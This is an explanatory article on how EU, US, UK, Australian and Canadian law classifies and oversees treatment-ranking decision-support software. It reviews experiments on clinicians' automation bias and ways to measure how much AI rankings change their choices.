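The proposed text puts all software in class I by default, then lists exceptions that cover most of it. Software that informs decisions in a critical or serious situation goes into class IIa, and so does software for a non-serious situation. COCIR concludes that class I appears impossible to reach. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* likewise expects almost all medical software to stay in class IIa or above. The diabetes tool would therefore stay in its current class.

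COCIR also objects to the proposal writing "inform" and "drive" into the law itself, because makers draft their own statements of intended purpose. A company could write that its product "informs" clinical management and get a lower risk class than a competitor with a similar product. COCIR would replace the distinction with a test of oversight by a health care professional. It suggests asking whether a qualified professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it and can reject it, and whether the oversight is "clinically meaningful rather than merely formal".

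Those questions are better, but COCIR's draft rule applies to output "intended to be used with" professional oversight, so the maker's wording would still decide the class. A company can write "for use under professional oversight" as easily as "informs", so a regulator would need evidence that the oversight happens. COCIR's members would also benefit from the proposal, which would put software for non-serious situations in class I with or without oversight.

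The European Parliament is still working on the revision. Its rapporteur published a draft report in July 2026 with further changes to the software rule. Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision* describes them as arguably simpler to apply but of little help to makers hoping for class I. On 3 December the public health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December. It can then begin negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The current Rule 11 applies until Parliament and the Council agree.

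### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates AI systems across many sectors and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside "notified body" to assess it. A class IIa ranking tool would therefore usually be high-risk. A class I tool that its maker certifies alone would avoid both the outside assessment and the high-risk duties, so the boundary between the two classes matters more than it did before the Act. The Act doesn't cover tools that only apply rules written by people.

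Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
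- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The Act identifies automation bias as a particular concern for systems that provide recommendations for human decisions. A ranking tool is exactly this kind of system, and none of the four US criteria addresses the problem as directly. Still, Article 14 is about what the design enables people to do. A maker could supply a training module on automation bias and a clearly visible override button, and the doctor in the full clinic could complete the module, ignore the button and order drug A for everyone. Knowing about the bias may not protect her from it, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

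Article 26 sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. A deployer must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

"Support" could be the most useful word in the article. A hospital that expects doctors to see a patient and review a ranking in eight minutes has arguably not supported their oversight. But the Act doesn't set a minimum time or a maximum agreement rate (the share of cases in which the clinician's final choice is the top option). The logs may not help much if they record what the tool displayed but not what the doctor would have chosen without it.

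These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national assessment bodies weren't ready. The law firm Cobalt notes that high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. The original date was 2 August 2027.

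The amendment also softened a duty that already applied. Hospitals previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy", and now must take measures to support its development.

Even in 2028, Articles 14 and 26 may not apply in their present form to medical devices. The amendment allows the Commission to limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. Limiting the duties on automation bias would be hard to justify, because the MDR doesn't mention it. The Parliament's health committee wants to go further and remove requirements that duplicate device law, with the Commission writing rules specifically for AI-based devices. According to caleaeuropeana.ro, the committee also wants health care institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. For ranking tools, the content of those rules will matter more than which law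 contains them.

### When a score is already the decision

Data protection law comes closest to a test of whether people actually follow the software. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include explicit consent, and they are narrower for decisions that use health data. A treatment decision signed by a doctor might seem to fall outside Article 22 because a human has made it.

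The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) makes that less certain. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied information about a loan applicant to a bank, which then refused the loan. The applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the agency disclosed only its general method. Whether the applicant had a right to more detail depended partly on who had made the decision. If only the bank had, SCHUFA's score was merely a step in preparing that decision.

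The Court held that producing the score was itself automated decision-making where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. It gave two main reasons. First, the German court had said that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this finding makes the score a decision. Second, Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern that treating the score as preparation would let companies circumvent Article 22 and leave a gap in people's rights.

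There is a decent case for extending this to treatment rankings. A ranking tool uses personal data to predict something about a person's health, and the resulting treatment can affect her far more than a refused loan. If a clinic's doctors order the top option for nearly every patient, they could be drawing on the ranking as strongly as the bank drew on the score. The same gap in protection could also arise, because the maker may be the only one who can explain how the drugs were ranked. The reference to contracts isn't a complete obstacle, since German law treats medical treatment as a contract, and choosing a drug is arguably part of carrying it out.

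There are also strong arguments against extending the Court's reasoning to treatment rankings. The case involved three parties, and the Court worried that the loan applicant couldn't get an explanation from either company. A hospital that runs the tool on its own patients' data is directly answerable to them under the GDPR, so they may not face that problem. A ranking also leaves drugs B, C and D available, whereas a low credit score rules out the loan. The doctor has a professional duty to consider whether the drug suits this patient, and the patient can refuse it. If A and B are nearly tied, it is doubtful that the ranking has a "significant" effect at all.

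Another problem is that, in medicine, doctors' agreement with an accurate tool in "almost all cases" wouldn't show whether they follow its ranking or check it. A court would need a measurement of how often the ranking changed the doctors' choices.

The judgment probably doesn't apply to an ordinary consultation in which the doctor weighs the options and discusses them with the patient. It is much more likely to apply to a clinic where an outside company supplies the rankings, the software prepares the orders, and doctors sign forty of them at the end of the day. The same ranking tool could fall within Article 22 in one clinic and outside it in another, which gives hospitals a legal reason to keep evidence that their doctors review the rankings.

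### The United Kingdom, Australia and Canada

Device law in Great Britain is based on the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules. British regulators generally treat decision support software as a device if it applies reasoning to a patient's data, but not if it only displays reference material. Britain's classification rules come from older EU directives and have left much of this software in class I. In 2022 the government said it intended to adopt rules closer to the IMDRF's categories.

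Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, British data protection law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A routine signature might not count, although the Act doesn't specify how much thought is enough.

Australia introduced an exemption for some decision support software in 2021. To qualify, the software must be intended by its maker only to provide or support recommendations to health professionals, and not to process images or signals directly from other devices or to replace clinical judgement. Exempt software is still a device, so its supplier has to notify the regulator and meet basic safety principles, but doesn't have to enter it in the national register. The class of non-exempt software depends on the harm it could cause, and is generally lower when a professional receives the recommendation than when a patient does.

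Canada excludes software from its device rules if it meets four conditions that closely resemble the US criteria. The main difference is in the last condition, which in Health Canada's guidance is that the maker does not intend the software to replace a professional's clinical judgement. The US criterion also requires the maker to intend to enable independent review. For software that isn't excluded, Health Canada uses the IMDRF's categories to help set the class.

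The diabetes tool could plausibly qualify for both the Australian exemption and the Canadian exclusion if regulators accept its use of laboratory results and its maker describes it as supporting the doctor. The table compares what each regime takes into account.

| Regime | Stated purpose | Possible harm | Actual reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, non-device CDS | Decides whether the exclusion applies | Mostly a secondary factor | No |
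| EU, MDR Rule 11 | Decides whether software is a device, and affects its class | Sets the class | No |
| EU, AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Matters through the device class | Matters through the device class | Indirectly, through oversight and monitoring |
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Not decisive | The effect on the person must be significant | Yes, after SCHUFA |
| Great Britain, device law | Decides whether software is a device | Affects the class | No |
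| Australia, device law | Decides whether the exemption applies | Sets the class if the software isn't exempt | No |
| Canada, device law | Decides whether the exclusion applies | Affects the class if the software isn't excluded | No |

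## How much does a ranking change what clinicians choose?

Most of the legal tests don't settle how much a ranking influences the clinicians who read it. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing clinicians' choices with and without a tool's advice. Their estimates of the share of decisions that change range from almost none to more than half.

In the invented diabetes example, a doctor may order drug A because the advice's content persuades her: she believes the tool's prediction that A will work best. She may also order A because it is at the top of the screen, where she looks first, or because the software has already filled in a prescription for it and ordering B would take extra clicks. Position and effort would favour A even if the two drugs were tied, so more accurate predictions wouldn't remove their influence. Most experimental evidence on AI advice concerns the influence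 of its content.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians in the United States, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician read 17 short written cases, five without advice and twelve with a list of five drugs. The first drug on the list was highlighted as the recommendation, and the list came with scores such as the predicted chance that the patient would stay on the drug for at least three months.

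The researchers simulated the lists, so they could decide when the tool would be wrong. In eight cases, the top drug was one a panel of five experts had rated a best choice for the patient. In the other four, the researchers replaced it with a drug the panel had rated a poor choice, such as venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, and left the rest of the list unchanged. They attributed each list to a different model so that participants wouldn't form a view of how accurate the tool was.

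A clinician scored 1 for choosing a drug the panel rated best, 0.5 for a fair choice and 0 for a poor one.

| Advice | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | 0.333 to 0.381 |
| Correct top drug | 0.384 | 0.365 to 0.403 |
| Wrong top drug | 0.299 | 0.275 to 0.322 |
| All lists together | 0.356 | 0.340 to 0.371 |

Overall, the lists made no difference to the average score. A wrong top drug lowered it by 0.058, while a correct one raised it by 0.027, a gain small enough to be chance. The two effects cancelled out because there were twice as many correct lists as wrong ones. Always ordering the top drug would have scored 0.667, so these clinicians gained little of the possible benefit from the correct lists, while the wrong ones still did some harm.

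Clinicians didn't seem to notice the harm. Their average confidence was between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale whether the advice was right, wrong or absent. Those more familiar with machine learning agreed with the recommendation much less often, from 34% of the time among the "not at all familiar" to 5% among the "extremely familiar". But they also chose worse drugs on average, so ignoring the tool wasn't a sign of better judgement.

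The wrong drug was both highlighted and listed first, so the experiment can't separate the influence of the recommendation from that of the drug's position.

### A real ranking of sepsis treatments

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a working model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The model estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital under different combinations of the two and ranks the combinations by that risk. On the records of 6,928 past patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what the doctors had done, but this advantage seemed to disappear in complex cases.

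Researchers gave complex cases to 228 critical care physicians in the United States. They randomly assigned each physician to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also handled one randomly chosen case without advice. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment for each case.

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose it in 26.8% of decisions, while unaided physicians chose the same treatment in 8.0%. The recommendation therefore changed roughly 19 decisions in 100. The effect was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, which is what one would expect if physicians couldn't tell good advice from bad. But the quality of their decisions remained surprisingly good.

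| Advice | Physicians' choices rated optimal | Optimal if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

This is partly because physicians adjusted poor recommendations. The treatments formed a grid, with the amount of fluid along one side and the amount of vasopressor along the other. When the single recommendation was poor, 38.8% of decisions were one step away from it, compared with 25.5% without advice, a difference that could be due to chance. When the recommendation was good, the share one step away fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3% with it. Counting only exact matches with the top option would classify all those adjusted decisions as independent, although the tool probably influenced many of them.

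These results give little reason to accept the FDA's view that a list of options supports judgement while a single output directs it. Showing physicians several options raised the share of decisions that matched one of them from 15.6% to 38.5%, again with no sign that physicians could distinguish good options from poor ones. Some complained of getting conflicting suggestions with similar confidence. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. However, the experiment doesn't show that single recommendations are better. None of the three formats produced significantly better or worse decisions than no advice, and the gap between one recommendation and several options could also be due to chance.

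Other experiments also find that advice changes doctors' treatment decisions. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians in a simulated intensive care unit changed their dose of fluids or vasopressors in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion (95% interval 40% to 52%). That figure is higher partly because it counts any change of dose, and some physicians might have changed their minds on a second look anyway. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classed some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses, whatever they thought of AI in general or of this system's reliability.

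### Wrong advice from language models

Most experiments with language models have been about diagnosis, where it is easier to agree on a right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

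Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice also lowered the share of first-choice diagnoses that were correct by an adjusted 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so if the harm occurred only in the other three, it was about twice as large there. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Because the trial compares flawed advice with good advice, it doesn't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have without AI.

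*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some of them, chosen at random. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden.

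When the assistant was hidden, doctors still made the same mistake as it did in nearly four cases in ten, presumably because the case misled both of them. Without that comparison, all of the 55.8% would have looked like deference. The remaining 17-point gap may be real, but with so few doctors it could also be chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% interval 0.89 to 5.19). The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's three diagnoses was correct, from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

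Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own errors rather than planted ones in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered questions, many about diagnosis or treatment, then saw the model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. When physicians had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time (95% interval 56.9% to 71.4%). When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time (51.0% to 78.4%), so they gave up a correct answer in about one case in three. Overall, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

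The model in that study was Llama-4 Scout, and much better ones are now available. Better models make fewer mistakes, but physicians may catch a larger or smaller share of those that remain. How the advice appears on screen seems to matter. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained planted errors, and those who also saw accuracy ratings and a traffic-light signal scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

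### Anchoring, time pressure and experience

Anchoring is easier to see when an AI system gives a number, because a clinician's final answer can move part of the way towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the participants repeated the estimates with an AI model's prediction on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

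The researchers treated the second estimate as a weighted mix of the first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's prediction (weight 0.44). A pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would typically give a second estimate near 30%. In earlier research on advice, people moved only about 30% of the way toward the advice on average.

Anchoring probably doesn't account for all of that 0.44. The model's prediction is based on the same image the pathologist sees, so a careful second estimate would tend to move towards an accurate prediction even if the pathologist never saw it. But Rosbach and colleagues found that estimates also moved towards inaccurate predictions, though less strongly.

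For half the images, participants had only ten seconds. Under this time limit, the weight they gave the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight they gave their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This is modest evidence that doctors in a full clinic would rely more on the AI, though their time pressure comes from a queue of patients rather than a ten-second countdown.

The researchers also checked which estimates crossed 25%, a threshold that matters for a type of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, or about 7%, a participant who had been on the correct side of the threshold followed a wrong prediction to the other side. The countdown didn't make this more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth when it was used. The rate would be higher if it covered only the assessments in which the model was wrong. Participants followed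 the model from the wrong side to the correct side only 29 times, so these reversals did more harm than good at the threshold, even though the AI made participants' percentages more accurate on average.

More experienced participants relied on the model somewhat less. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that found the same pattern with much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

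More experienced clinicians don't always use advice better. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 65.8% of the cases where it differed from their own, compared with 84.0% for senior residents. But when the professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final diagnosis was correct only 42.3% of the time.

### Position and effort

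None of these experiments isolates the effect of rank. Sivaraman and colleagues come closest, because they compared showing clinicians one recommendation with showing them several options. Clinicians chose the single recommendation 18.8 percentage points more often than they did unaided. When shown two or three options to consider, they chose one of those options 22.9 points more often, an average of roughly 8 to 11 points per option. The influence of the advice therefore seems to be spread across the listed options, but the figures don't show whether it is stronger for the first option than for the third.

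To test the effect of position, researchers could show every doctor the same four diabetes drugs with the same predictions and randomise the order. If doctors choose drug A more often when it is listed first than when it is listed third, the difference is the rank effect. A natural place to look for this effect is between drugs with nearly equal predictions, such as A and B. To test the effect of effort, researchers could keep the order fixed and randomise whether the software has already prepared a prescription for A.

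Many studies of AI advice use a format that cannot test how a ranking affects choice. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, point out that many systems carry out the whole analysis and ask users only whether they agree with the recommendation. With only one recommendation on the screen, researchers cannot compare the effect of being listed first with that of being listed second. Written cases also tend to leave out differences in effort, because selecting drug B in a questionnaire usually takes as long as selecting drug A.

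Effort probably matters in a clinic, as it did in the labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite. Even without AI, any drug menu has to list something first, and an order set with one dose already ticked makes every other dose slower to order. A hospital that adds a ranking tool to such a system could therefore mistake the menu's influence for the ranking's, unless it compares what doctors choose from the same menu with the ranking on and off.

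### When clinicians ignore good advice

Not all of the evidence shows deference. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, which is not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a later trial on managing patients. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, though they took longer and did not necessarily do better than GPT-4 alone.

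Specialists can be particularly unlikely to change their judgement in response to AI. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested an AI system that correctly identified every case of a severely narrowed heart valve. Cardiologists working alone had misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases. After they saw the AI's output, their reporting patterns stayed much the same, especially among the most experienced. The cardiologists kept their independence, but that does not help a patient whose valve problem is missed.

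Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that automation bias may be weaker among experts doing their own work than much of the research implies. Several studies that found the bias used online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. But this explanation is tentative, because the review compares studies from several fields that differ in many ways. The mammography results are a strong counterexample, since those participants were radiologists reading mammograms. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people tend to rely more on AI when they have to predict an uncertain future, as clinicians do when choosing a treatment.

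### From written cases to real patients

Vignette studies are good at showing that advice causes clinicians to change their decisions, because researchers can randomise who sees the advice, use cases with an agreed answer, and plant errors that would be unethical with real patients. This is enough to establish that wrong advice can lead trained physicians to make mistakes they would otherwise avoid.

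These experiments are much worse at showing how often wrong recommendations mislead clinicians in practice. The harm a tool does depends on how often it is wrong, and the researchers chose that rate, making a third of the recommendations wrong in the antidepressant experiment and half in the Pakistani trial. If a real tool were wrong in 2% of cases, it would have fewer chances to mislead anyone, but its users might also stop checking its recommendations. An hour-long experiment can't show how clinicians' behaviour changes as they get used to a tool over months.

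Other differences between online studies and clinical practice could push the result either way. A participant in an online study has no patient to harm and may think less carefully than she would at work. She also has no other patients waiting, and she may be more alert to errors because she knows she is in a study. A real patient can say that she hates needles, which might lead the doctor to choose something other than the top option for a reason no vignette includes. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures such as reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians.

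Evidence from real care is mixed too. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot assisted patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers detected no difference between the notes of physicians whose patients had used it and those of other physicians, including in diagnoses and treatment plans. But the chatbot didn't rank treatments, and notes can be similar on average even if some decisions changed.

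The much older software in electrocardiogram machines gives more cause for concern. It prints an automated interpretation of the heart's rhythm, and *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which it had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of these cases, and in 10% of them patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent clots.

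## How can a clinician's independence be measured?

The agreement rate is the easiest figure to collect, because a hospital only needs to know how often doctors ordered the option the tool ranked first. But the hospital can conclude very little from this rate alone. Suppose doctors using the diabetes tool order the top option for 85% of their patients. The ranking has raised that share by 5 percentage points if they would have chosen the same option for 80% without the tool, but by 35 points if they would have chosen it for 50%.

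Low agreement with the tool doesn't prove independence either. If doctors prescribe the top-ranked option for half their patients but would have chosen it for only 20% unaided, the tool has changed the prescription for at least 30% of patients.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM used agreement rates to promote Watson for Oncology, a system that sorted cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". In a December 2016 post, *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, an IBM doctor reported that in a test at Manipal Hospitals in India, Watson's advice had matched the decisions of the hospital's tumour board, a panel of cancer specialists, in 90% of breast cancer cases.

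The board had made those decisions without seeing Watson's advice. The 90% therefore measures agreement between two separate opinions and can't show how Watson would influence a doctor who read its advice. If anything, it estimates how often doctors would choose the tool's treatments unaided, which is the number missing from the diabetes example. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* lists a breast cancer tool called OncoDoc2. Specialist meetings agreed with it 93.4% of the time when they used it and 72.9% when they didn't. Using OncoDoc2 may have added about 20 points to its rate, whereas Watson had no influence on the similar rate of 90%.

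The procedure at Manipal also favoured agreement. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) explain in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* that the board had made some of its decisions up to two years before Watson analysed the cases. To allow for new drugs and guidelines, the board reconsidered every case in which it had disagreed with Watson, but none in which it had agreed, so the rate of agreement could not fall. It rose from 73% to 90% in IBM's account, and the published figure for 638 cancers was 93%. IBM took the rise as a sign that Watson had kept up with the science, which may be partly right.

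The result also depends on what counts as agreement. The Manipal study counted "for consideration" treatments as well as "recommended" ones. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) had full data on 1,738 cases from seven studies. Doctors chose a "recommended" treatment in 55% of them and a "for consideration" treatment in another 29%, so the agreement rate for the same decisions could be reported as 55% or 84%.

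For metastatic breast cancer, agreement between Watson and doctors at Manipal was only 45%. IBM wrote that "Watson wasn't wrong", because the doctors had often overridden good advice to suit a patient's circumstances. That may be true, but if agreement shows that the tool is accurate and disagreement shows that doctors are thinking for themselves, no result could count against the tool. *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, a 2017 IBM post, reported agreement ranging from 96% for lung cancer in India to 49% for some stomach cancers in South Korea. IBM attributed the low figure to local guidelines and drug availability, which have little to do with how independently a doctor thinks.

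In a later study, *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) asked oncologists at an American hospital to choose treatments for breast cancer cases before and after seeing Watson's advice. Some specialised in breast cancer and others mainly treated different cancers. Agreement here again includes "for consideration" treatments.

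| Oncologists | Agreement before | Agreement after | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer specialists | 89.7% | 88.5% | 6.4% |
| Other oncologists | 75.5% | 95.3% | about 39% |

The "after" column alone shows that both groups mostly agreed with Watson, but not that one group changed its decisions about six times as often as the other. McNamara and colleagues, some of whom worked for IBM, describe the second group's shift as an improvement, but they judged it against Watson's own categories, so any move towards Watson's preferred treatments counted as one. The specialists' unaided agreement with Watson is some evidence that the shift was an improvement.

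### Switch rate

The switch rate starts from the clinician's first judgement, the treatment she records before seeing the ranking. It covers only the cases in which that judgement differed from the top option:

Switch rate = changes to the top option ÷ cases where the first judgement differed from it

Suppose each doctor in the opening example sees 100 patients and always keeps the system's top option when it matches their first judgement. If their first judgement matches it in 80 cases and they switch to it in 5 of the other 20, their switch rate is 25%. If their first judgement matches it in 50 cases and they switch to it in 35 of the other 50, their switch rate is 70%. In both cases, their final choices agree with the system 85% of the time.

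*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the same formula under the name "switch fraction". The measure leaves out cases where the doctor and the tool agreed from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, they don't show whether the doctor relied on the tool. A doctor who wanted drug A and then saw it ranked first may have ignored the list or may have been ready to follow it.

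Published figures often give changed decisions as a share of all cases, not just those where the clinician initially disagreed with the tool. Xu, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2020) found that ten oncologists changed their decisions for 105 of 1,977 breast cancer patients, or 5%, after seeing a tool's advice. According to OncLive's *IBM Seeks Niche for Watson for Oncology*, the Manipal board changed 13.6% of its decisions in 1,000 cases after receiving information from Watson. But if the board had initially disagreed with Watson in 200 of those cases, and all 136 changes were towards Watson's advice, the switch rate in those disagreements would be 68%.

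Doctors sometimes change their minds when they look at a case twice, so not every change is a response to the tool. In McNamara and colleagues' study, specialists changed about five of 78 decisions, yet the number that matched Watson's acceptable treatments fell from 70 to 69. A careful study would therefore include a group of doctors who reconsider their decisions without seeing a ranking, and subtract their rate of change from that of the doctors who see one.

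It is also unclear how well the measure carries over to ordinary clinics. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 collected decisions in sequence, typically before and after the advice, and 20 tested novices. A doctor who has written down "drug B" before seeing the advice may feel committed to that choice. In a clinic where the ranking appears as soon as she opens the record, she might never form a first judgement, and the tool could influence her more than the study suggests.

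### Weight of advice

Some decisions are amounts rather than choices, and a doctor can move part of the way towards the tool's answer. The weight of advice measures how far she moves:

Weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

If a doctor first chooses a dose of 10 units, sees that the tool recommends 20 and settles on 18, she has moved 8 of the 10 units towards the recommendation, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.8. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. A choice between drug A and drug B has no halfway point, so for a ranking tool the measure works best on doses or on the doctor's own estimate of each drug's chance of success.

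Rosbach and colleagues describe several problems with the formula. It gives no value when the first judgement equals the advice, because the divisor is zero. A doctor who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight, and one who overshoots it gets a weight above 1. Some researchers cut these values off at 0 and 1, which can hide how strongly people reacted. Rosbach and colleagues instead divided the size of the doctor's move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance from the advice. The result always falls between 0 and 1, but it loses information about direction. In the dosing example, final doses of 30 and about 16.7 both score 0.67.

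The pathologists averaged 0.51 on this version, and the paper cites a study of general practitioners estimating cancer risk in which the ordinary weight averaged about 0.54. Whether such weights are too high depends on how accurate the tool is compared with the doctor. Averaging two equally good, independent estimates gives the tool a weight of 0.5. If the doctor's typical error is twice the tool's, and the errors are unbiased and independent, the most accurate weight for the tool is 0.8, so the doctor who moved from 10 to 18 could have given the advice exactly the right weight.

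### Seeded errors

The strongest evidence that clinicians judge independently comes from cases where the tool is wrong. Researchers can create these cases with seeded errors, which means deliberately ranking a wrong treatment first. Suppose doctors judge 100 such cases and are right in 70 before they see the ranking, but then switch to the wrong top option in 21 of those 70.

Over-reliance rate = right first judgements changed to the wrong top option ÷ all right first judgements = 21 ÷ 70 = 30%

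The other 30 cases don't belong in the calculation because the doctors had no right answer to give up. Dividing by all 100 would lower the rate to 21%, and adding 900 cases with sound rankings would bring it down to 2.1%, although the doctors' behaviour would be the same. For the same reason, Rosbach and colleagues' 7% isn't comparable with the 30% here.

The rate also depends on which errors the researchers plant. Most doctors will probably reject a drug that the patient is allergic to, but fewer will notice that the tool's estimate of her kidney function is wrong. A good test would include both kinds of error and report the results for each separately. It should also include some lists without the best drug, to test for errors of omission.

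Real tools may well make errors like these. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) describes documents, seen by the medical news site Stat, that cited "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". IBM disputed the account, and Morris reports that no patients were harmed. Even so, a hospital could not have learned from an average agreement rate how its oncologists would respond to such a recommendation.

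### Randomising what doctors see

The tests described so far all depend on a first judgement or a planted error. A hospital can avoid both by having the tool rank treatments for every patient but showing the list for only a random half, then comparing how often doctors choose the top option in each half. If they choose it for 85% of patients when they can see the list and 80% when they can't, showing the list raises the rate by 5 percentage points. Cusacovich and colleagues hid their diagnostic assistant at random in this way, though with simulated patients.

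This design measures the combined influence of the predictions, the order and any prepared prescription, including influence that doctors don't notice. However, after a few months, doctors may know what the tool would recommend and follow it even when the list is hidden, which would make the tool's influence look smaller than it is. An average can also hide opposite effects, if the list makes some doctors more likely to choose drug A and others less likely.

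The hospital can isolate the effect of order by randomly swapping options that are nearly tied, such as drugs A and B. Suppose doctors choose A for 66 of 100 patients when it comes first and for 44 of another 100 when it comes second. The estimated rank effect is 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 35, so the true effect could be modest or very large. The interval would be wider if only a few doctors made all the decisions, because each doctor's choices tend to be alike. For a good chance of detecting an effect of only 5 points, the hospital would need roughly 1,600 patients for each order.

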